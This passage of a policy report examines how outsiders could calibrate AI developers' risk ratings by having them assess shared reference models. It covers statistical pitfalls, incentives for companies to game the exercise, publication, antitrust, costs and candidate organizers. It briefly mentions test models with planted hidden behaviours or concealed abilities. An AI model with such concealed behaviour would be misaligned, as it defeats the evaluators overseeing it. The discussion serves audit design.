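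King and colleagues then recorded where each respondent stood relative to the vignettes. With three vignettes, for example, a self-rating below the lowest vignette scores 1, a self-rating equal to it scores 2, one between the lowest and the middle scores 3, and so on up to 7. This correction reversed the comparison between the two countries. In China, 40% of respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses.

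This method needs only ordered categories, so it could also work for developers that rate risks as "low", "moderate" or "high". But a developer with three labels will often give several reference systems the same label, and its rating of its own model will then be almost as hard to place as C's.

The correction assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the vignettes. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to others demand more evidence before they credit themselves with "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same thing, apart from random error. It fails if some people think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about personal connections.

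Studies of health surveys have found problems with both assumptions. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) tested widely used vignettes on more than 52,000 people in ten countries. Response consistency held fairly well, but people from different countries and social groups seemed to think the same vignette described different levels of health. The paper concludes that these vignettes did not make people's health ratings comparable. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia, although people within some of the countries understood the vignettes in the same way.

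*Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2009) used English data on mobility and cognitive ability and rejected vignette equivalence for both. Its main test also rejected response consistency for both, but a weaker test with less demanding assumptions did not reject it for cognitive ability.

In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011), Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tried a more direct test. People first described and rated their own health in five areas. In a later interview they rated vignettes that, unknown to them, described their own health. If people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to themselves (response consistency), the two sets of ratings should not differ systematically. The ratings did not differ systematically for sleep, but they did for mobility, concentration, breathing and mood. In those four areas, either response consistency or the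 experiment's other assumptions failed, and some of the analysis pointed to the other assumptions.

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public rating their own health. Experts may understand a description more uniformly, and *Anchoring the Experts*, by Bakker, Edwards and colleagues, applies vignettes to expert ratings of political parties in different countries. But an AI developer, unlike these experts, rates a product that it built and wants to sell.

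### Whether developers judge their own models by the same standard

A developer might judge its own model more leniently because a high rating could delay a release. Even without that motive, it might be more lenient because it knows more about its own model and may need a smaller margin for uncertainty. But its tests could also lead it to rate its own model as riskier, because a developer usually has more practice at eliciting the abilities of its own models and might find dangers there that it would miss in a reference model.

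Even a modest double standard can make the correction wrong. Suppose B judges its own model ten times more leniently than it judges the references. B rated its model −6, but would have rated it −5 by the standard it applied to the references. That puts the model level with R2, which A rates −4, so an outsider who trusted the simple correction would underestimate A's likely rating by a factor of ten.

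Organizers could adapt Kapteyn and colleagues' experiment to test whether a developer judges its own models by a different standard than it applies to others. They would write a dossier on one of the developer's existing models, remove the identifying details, and give it to staff who had not worked on that model. If the staff rated the disguised model as much more dangerous than the developer had, the developer might be using two standards. But the dossier might also have left out something reassuring, much as a health vignette can omit what a person knows about their own body. The staff might also recognize the model, in which case a matching rating would be weak evidence that the developer uses a single standard.

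The other assumption is easier to satisfy for an AI system that developers can run than for a person in a short description, because every developer can test the same weights. But the deployment is hypothetical, and developers could interpret its written description differently.

*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a tension between the two assumptions in a study of patients' quality of life. A very specific vignette leaves less room for interpretation, but patients may find it harder to identify with the person described and so judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves. A reference case with an unusual set of tools and customers could have the same effect on a developer whose products are very different.

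The order of the ratings also matters. King and colleagues recommend asking people about themselves before they see the vignettes. Developers could similarly lock their own model's rating before they rate the reference models. Otherwise, a company could make its own model look safer by rating the reference models as riskier.

### Five or six developers are a small sample

Perhaps five or six frontier developers would take part, far fewer than the 43 banks in the latest European exercise. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, give advice for comparisons between chemical laboratories with fewer than 30 participants and warn that statistics become increasingly unreliable below that number, especially below 20. The table applies their formulas at a 95% confidence level, assuming that results are normally distributed and participants are a random sample from a large population.

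| Participants | Largest likely error in the mean, in true standard deviations | Measured standard deviation as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.41 to 1.60 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.63 to 1.37 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.74 to 1.26 |

With six developers, the measured dispersion could easily be less than half the true value or more than one and a half times that value. A fall in dispersion from one round to the next would therefore be weak evidence that developers' procedures had become more alike.

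Sampling error is somewhat smaller because there are few frontier developers to sample from. Kuselman and Fajgelj provide a correction for small populations and illustrate it with an Israeli motor-oil comparison in which 6 to 10 of 12 possible laboratories took part. If six of eight frontier developers participated, this correction would reduce the likely error in the mean from 0.80 to 0.43 standard deviations. If all eight participated, there would be no sampling error, though each developer's own results would still vary by chance.

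Tests for outliers are nearly useless in such small groups. A common rule is to flag any result more than two standard deviations from the mean. But an extreme result also increases the standard deviation, and in a group of n results none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For five results the limit is 1.79, so the rule can't flag any of them. If four developers put a yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth put it at 1 in 10, the rule would not flag the fifth estimate on the logarithmic scale. With six developers the limit is 2.04, so the rule could flag one only if the other five almost exactly agreed.

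Finding causes by checking which methods go with high ratings is just as hard. Suppose three of six developers use human trials, and those three give the three highest ratings. This would happen by chance 1 time in 20 even if the trials made no difference. If organizers checked ten unrelated choices of method, each splitting the developers three and three, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would match the ratings this well. Even the Basel Committee's 17 banks were too few for robust conclusions of this kind. For AI developers, comparing intermediate results and rerunning individual stages would be far more informative.

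Organizers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance how large a gap matters. Kuselman and Fajgelj recommend judging results from small groups against an external standard instead of the spread of the participants' own results. For example, organizers could question any developer whose estimate is more than ten times the median or less than a tenth of it. They could also compare each gap with the uncertainty that the developer reported, but this would reward vagueness, because an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million is consistent with almost any result.

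### Repeating the assessments

In the simple model, the remainder mixes chance with real disagreement about a system. If B rated R3 unexpectedly high, B might have found a danger that the others missed, or its test runs might have produced a high rating by chance. One rating per developer and system isn't enough to tell which happened, so developers need to repeat at least some of their assessments.

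Suppose that repeated ratings of the same system by the same developer have a standard deviation of σ, and that two developers each assess m systems r times. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their offsets is:

σ × √(2 / (m × r))

If σ is 0.5 (about a factor of three) and each developer rates three systems once, the standard error is 0.41. The tenfold gap between A and B is 2.4 times the standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance, but a threefold gap could easily be due to chance. If each developer makes each assessment four times, the standard error falls to 0.20, and a threefold gap probably wouldn't be due to chance either.

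Developers can repeat automated tests fairly easily, but repeating the risk judgment is harder because people remember their previous answer. A second team would have to judge the same test results without knowing the first team's verdict. Even then, both teams might rely on the same company threat model, and repetition cannot correct an error they share.

### Agreement and accuracy

It would be tempting to treat the median rating as the truth and each developer's distance from it as an error. Thompson, in *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test*, shows what is wrong with this by splitting a laboratory's result into four parts:

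result = true value + error shared by all laboratories + the laboratory's own error + random variation

Averaging many results largely cancels the last two parts but does not reduce the shared error. If every AI developer overlooked the same route to a disaster and therefore estimated the risk ten times too low, the median would also be ten times too low. The developer offsets would stay the same, because they measure only distances between developers.

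Thompson nevertheless defends using the consensus as a reference value if many laboratories take part, they have checked their methods carefully, and methods based on different physical principles give the same answer. AI developers do not meet these conditions well, because there are few of them, they often use the same tests, and they have no catastrophes to check their estimates against.

He also notes that once every laboratory uses the same method, no one can detect that method's remaining bias. AI developers might copy each other's methods after each round of an exercise. Their ratings would then converge without necessarily becoming more accurate, and a shared mistake would be harder to notice.

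The way organizers correct errors can create false agreement too. Thompson describes studies in which coordinators send discrepant results back to the laboratories, then include revised results that are closer to the consensus and ignore those that are further away. To avoid this, organizers of an AI comparison could ask every developer to check its work, including those near the median, and publish the original ratings alongside any revisions.

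An outlier may be the only developer that is right. In the table above, the median rating of R3 is −4. If the true value were −3, A would be correct, B would be ten times too low and C a hundred times too low. CCQM (2013), an international committee on measurement in chemistry and biology, stresses that "anomalous" does not mean "wrong", because a correct value can look strange among poorer measurements. The committee advises excluding a result from the reference value only if someone has found a specific mistake or the participant has withdrawn it. It also recommends checking whether a participant's results are consistently high or low across several materials, which is what a developer offset measures.

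Only a system with a known answer can expose an error that all developers share. Kuselman and Fajgelj recommend sending laboratories samples whose composition only the organizers know. Models with a planted property can similarly test parts of an AI assessment, such as finding a hidden behaviour or eliciting a concealed ability. If every developer missed the property, organizers would know that the developers' methods shared a weakness. But no one can plant a known probability of catastrophe, so shared errors in estimates of real-world harm could still go unnoticed.

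### Low ratings and motives

B's offset may be low because B elicited less of the models' ability, assumed less capable attackers, or had more confidence in defenders. The low offset therefore does not show that B wants to play down risks. B also gains little from giving a low rating to a model it did not build.

Researchers had much more evidence when they linked banks' low risk estimates to a shortage of capital, because they could follow the same banks over time. The closest equivalent for AI would be a developer that keeps rating the reference systems as before but rates its own models as less risky when it is under pressure to release them. Outsiders would still have to rule out the possibility that the developer's newer models were actually safer.

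## Incentives, confidentiality, cost and who would run the exercise

Outsiders would use a developer's ratings of the reference models to interpret its ratings of its own models. This would give the developer a reason to influence the result, and even an honest developer may work differently if it knows others will check its work.

### Extra care on a known test

A developer that tests the reference model more thoroughly than usual can make its own models look safer than they are. Suppose the reference model and the developer's own model each succeed in 2% of independent attempts at a simulated attack. If the developer gives its own model the usual 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If it gives the reference model 100 attempts, the chance rises to 87%. The developer's model would then seem less dangerous than the reference model, even though the two are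 equally capable.

Organizers could try to hide which cases belong to the exercise, but this is difficult because staff who download another company's weights know that the model isn't theirs. A few senior managers could agree to take part and pass the case to the testing team as a routine review of a competitor's model. Or organizers could ask, without warning, for assessments that developers have already made, such as OpenAI's 2025 biology tests of three Chinese models. Neither approach covers the last stages well. The managers who know about the exercise may also decide the verdict, and a company has little reason to decide which safeguards a competitor's model needs.

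Auditors could instead check afterwards how the developer did the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to staff and to records of computing use and company decisions. Auditors could then see whether a developer had assigned its best people to the reference model, or whether executives had spent unusually long on the verdict. But they can rule out significant deception only at the highest of the paper's four levels of assurance, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an audit would probably reveal unusual effort but might miss falsified records.

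Organizers can correct for some of the extra effort if developers report how much effort they spent assessing the reference model and their last major release. Here is an invented example.

| | Last own release | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours on setup | 40 | 160 |
| Staff hours on elicitation | 400 | 600 |
| Attempts per task | 20 | 100 |

The additional setup time is legitimate because the model is unfamiliar. Organizers can limit scoring to the first 20 attempts at each task. They cannot undo the extra 200 hours of elicitation, but the developer could lock in a provisional verdict after 400 hours and a final one after 600. Comparing the two would show how much the extra hours changed the verdict, although staff could still work harder than usual during the first 400. If the developer responded by putting 600 hours into its next release as well, the comparison would become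 fairer and the release would be better assessed.

Once organizers publish the first round's results, developers know how their peers rated each model and can move their own ratings toward the median in later rounds. Every round should therefore include at least one new system, although a new system has no earlier ratings that would show how a developer's standards have changed.

### Reasons to rate an open-weight model as dangerous

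Some developers could benefit directly from a high risk rating for an open-weight model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines provisions in safety frameworks that let a company reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that the company would add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind, for example, considers competitors' public models when it judges its own releases.

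An open-weight model will usually have weaker safeguards, so whether the provision applies depends mainly on the model's capabilities, which the developer would be rating in the exercise. Suppose a company rates its own model 70 out of 100 and treats any model within 5 points as similar. It has to keep its safeguards if it rates the open-weight model 60, but can relax them if it rates that model 66. Grading some borderline answers generously could be enough to change the outcome.

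Even an honest rating can be wrong. GovAI warns that companies find it very difficult to evaluate a competitor's capabilities accurately or to be sure that its safeguards are weaker than their own. An exercise with several developers could help them evaluate capabilities, because each company would see whether others reached similar results.

But relaxing safeguards can increase total risk even if the rating is accurate. GovAI's clearest example is accidents, such as harmful medical advice, which become more common as a model gains users. Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious accident a year for every million users. An open-weight model with 2 million users that lacks the safeguard would cause two accidents a year. If a company with 500 million users removed the same safeguard, it would cause another 500 a year. GovAI also worries that safeguards could erode gradually, and that one company's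 decision could lead many others to lower theirs at once.

One remedy would be to bar a company from using its own rating of a reference model to justify weaker safeguards, and to make it rely on the other participants' ratings, adjusted for their offsets. This removes the most direct incentive to inflate ratings, but if most participants' frameworks let them weaken safeguards on the basis of such ratings, they all still benefit from high ones. Organizers should therefore publish which participants' frameworks allow this and look for verdicts that seem too severe for the underlying test scores.

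Companies that release open-weight models may have the opposite bias, since a low rating supports their case for releasing weights. Including both kinds of company would help, but there is no reason to expect their biases to cancel exactly.

### What to publish

Attackers could use a detailed report on an open-weight model to learn which prompts or further training bring out its most dangerous abilities. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can often wait for a fix before publishing. Waiting helps much less with an open-weight model, because no one can fix the copies already downloaded.

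Developers may also want to protect their private tests. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers without showing anyone the questions. If they test a closed model on a competitor's servers, the competitor could read the questions and train future models on them. A government institute could host the closed model instead, but the model's owner would have to trust the institute with the weights.

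| Option | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every developer's results, methods and transcripts | Attackers can copy the methods, and private tests lose their value |
| Anonymized distribution | How much the developers disagree | No one can use the results to interpret a particular developer's ratings |
| Disclosure to a supervisor only | Whatever the supervisor decides to say | Outsiders have to trust the supervisor's judgment |

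Anonymity works better for banks because there are dozens of them. With six developers, each participant knows its own result and has only five others to identify. A verdict's wording may also identify the company, since a mention of "uplift level 1" would point to Google DeepMind.

Disclosing only to a supervisor protects sensitive details best, but outsiders would have the same problem as in the European bank exercise, where they cannot tell whether supervisors were right to accept most of the banks' explanations.

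A mix of public and confidential reporting seems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted reports, and give the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. For a calibration exercise, organizers could publish each developer's name, verdicts and offset, the stage at which it diverged from others, and its main reasons. They could share prompts, training methods and private questions only with a supervisor.

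The organizers, rather than the developers, should decide what to redact, and they should describe each omission in general terms. Grounds for redaction can be broad. For example, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let companies redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A company could probably fit most embarrassing findings into one of these categories.

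This compromise falls short of Cotra's standard, under which other scientists could reach their own conclusions from the published evidence. It also doesn't eliminate the danger. If five of six developers announce that a particular open-weight model would help a novice make a biological weapon, they would tell potential attackers which model to download. Organizers might have to share some biological verdicts only with governments.

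### Competition law, licences and foreign models

Frontier developers are competitors, so competition law limits what they can agree on. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. Comparing test results for a model that none of the participants sells is unlikely to raise legal problems. Questions about release carry more risk because the answers may reveal a company's commercial plans. If the developers then agreed to hold back similar products, a regulator could see this as an agreement to limit supply.

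The organizer can reduce the antitrust risk by collecting answers separately, keeping prices and future products out of the discussion, and leaving every company free to make its own release decisions. In the US, participants could also notify the authorities of a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must weigh the benefits of ventures covered by the act. Notification limits private damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it does not make the participants immune from antitrust liability.

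A narrower exemption covers cybersecurity. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft US bill that would renew until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. The exemption might cover details of an attack technique, but it probably would not cover a company's assessment of a model's biological risk.

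A model's licence can exclude some participants. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, the basis of the AuditBench models, requires a company to ask for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Google would probably have to ask. Organizers should get written permission from the model's creator for all participants before they announce which model they have chosen. The creator could refuse or impose conditions, so organizers also need a second candidate.

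Restrictions on foreign models are harder to plan for, because they vary by country and can change between rounds. Several governments have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Such a ban doesn't necessarily stop a private company from running the weights on an isolated computer, and CAISI, a US government body, has tested Chinese models. But a company's security rules or government contracts may be stricter than the law. Organizers could avoid most of these problems by using Amazon's Ergo or France's Mistral Large 4, though both are less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

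### What a light and a full exercise might cost

The following estimates use assumed prices, so they indicate only the rough scale of the costs.

Automated tests of an open-weight model are fairly cheap. In the institutes' agent exercise, each model made ten attempts at each of 119 cybersecurity puzzles, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is at most about 3 billion tokens per model, which would cost about $3,000 at $1 per million tokens. Moonshot's setup check took 15 hours on 16 processors, which would cost $720 at $3 per processor-hour.

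Specialists cost far more. At about $500,000 a year including overheads, one person costs roughly $10,000 a week.

Trials with human participants are also expensive, because they need many people. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task without AI, and researchers want to detect an increase to 25% with it. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the number of participants in each group is approximately:

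n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

Rounding up, a trial of one model needs 200 people, half of them without access to it. A second model adds another 100. If pay, supervision, materials and laboratory space cost $10,000 per person, a trial of two models costs $3 million.

The table compares a light exercise and a full one, each with six developers. The light exercise covers only cybersecurity and uses one open-weight model and one written dossier. The full exercise covers biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. It uses five systems and includes further training to elicit dangerous abilities and one shared human trial of two models.

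| Item | Light exercise | Full exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | 6 × 12 weeks × $10,000 = $0.72 million | 6 × 200 weeks × $10,000 = $12 million |
| Developers' computing | 6 × $20,000 = $0.12 million | 6 × $1 million = $6 million |
| Human trial | None | 300 × $10,000 = $3 million |
| Organizers' staff | 40 weeks × $10,000 = $0.4 million | 200 weeks × $10,000 = $2 million |
| Total | $1.24 million | $23 million |

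If every developer ran its own human trial, trials would cost $18 million instead of $3 million, and the total cost of the exercise would rise to $38 million. Sharing a trial saves money, but developers receive the same evidence, so the exercise no longer shows how well each of them designs trials. If the developers' staff needed twice as long as assumed, the full exercise with a shared trial would cost $35 million.

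Staffing the exercise may be harder than funding it. The full version would occupy about four specialists at each company for a year, and the company probably needs the same people to assess its own releases. Organizers could run the light version every year and the full one less often, but the light version's two cases in one field would provide little evidence of whether a developer is generally strict.

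Brundage and colleagues want to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In this exercise, each participant could pay a fixed fee into a common fund before testing starts, with no refund if it dislikes the result. The organizer would still depend on the companies' willingness to pay for another round, unless a government or philanthropist covered part of the cost.

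### Who could organize it

CAISI and the UK's AISI have the most relevant experience. They have tested open-weight models together, compared methods with other institutes, and handled closed models before release. They also don't sell AI models. But they may lack the staff for a large exercise, government priorities can change, and companies could decline to take part.

An industry body might get companies to cooperate more easily. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed talks between the three companies in September 2026, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call the proposed body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

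Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

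李's Chinese article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the working group has not decided whether the proposed AI safety organization would run tests itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources for increasingly complex tests, and how the two organizations would divide the work is undecided.

The authority's likely membership is a weakness for a calibration exercise. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of assessments. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Without Meta, the exercise would lack a company whose risk labels work very differently from OpenAI's. Three companies whose best models are closed would also rate competitors' open-weight models, and their own organization would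 set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Some people in the industry already fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors.

Independent auditors could also run the exercise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that in September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. If they hire different auditors, a favourable report could reflect either a safe company or a lenient auditor. The auditors would therefore need calibration too, for example by reviewing the same written dossier.

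Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors of the accord. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but Brundage and colleagues make a similar point. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body does not exist yet, but it would be well placed to make auditors assess common cases.

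The European Commission could draw on the EU's long experience with bank exercises, and its AI Office took part in the institutes' joint tests of AI agents. But the Commission also enforces the AI Act. Companies may be reluctant to give it candid answers that it could use in an investigation, unless it keeps the exercise separate from enforcement.

CAISI and AISI seem the best choice to run a first, light exercise, with an independent auditor to check the work logs. They could publish the names of companies that decline to take part or drop out. That would put some pressure on companies to participate but wouldn't compel them.

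### Whether any current rule requires it

The White House accord does not. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments that the administration published in December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap for technical safety controls |
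| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check compliance |

All of these commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None involves two companies assessing the same model. The companies could include a joint exercise in their roadmaps, and their new auditors could check it. The January deadline for minimum standards is probably too early for a joint exercise, because each company could meet it with its own standards.

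The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their own models that pose systemic risks, and it lets the Commission evaluate models too. It does not require companies to assess a common reference model. The Commission could encourage a joint exercise in a future version of its code of practice, but signing the code is voluntary. Banks with approved internal models, by contrast, have to take part in the European exercise.

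*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme and the power to block dangerous models. None of the duties the paper describes would require companies to assess the same model, though a regulator might be able to add that requirement.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How it could lead to a common exercise |
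|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators could compare their results with each company's own verdict |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The regulator could make participation a condition of a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The regulator could require every licensed organization to assess the same cases |

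The SAFE AI Act would reduce the need for calibration, because government evaluators could apply one procedure to every company's models. It is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the bill on 19 November, and the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

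The MONITOR Act most resembles the rules for banks, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would instead make calibration more important. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, praises it for licensing competing verifiers and not writing a single testing method into law. Competition may improve the methods, but companies could also look for the most lenient verifier. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the requirement for outside reviews.

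State laws offer another route. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws could make developers' written procedures easier to compare, but publishing a framework is different from applying it to a shared model. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override, for three years, state rules on evaluation standards for frontier models. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

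Legislators may also impose requirements before methods for meeting them are available. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. A legal duty to compare verdicts would have the same weakness if nobody had tried comparing them first. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, but it would at least leave enough time for a light voluntary exercise.
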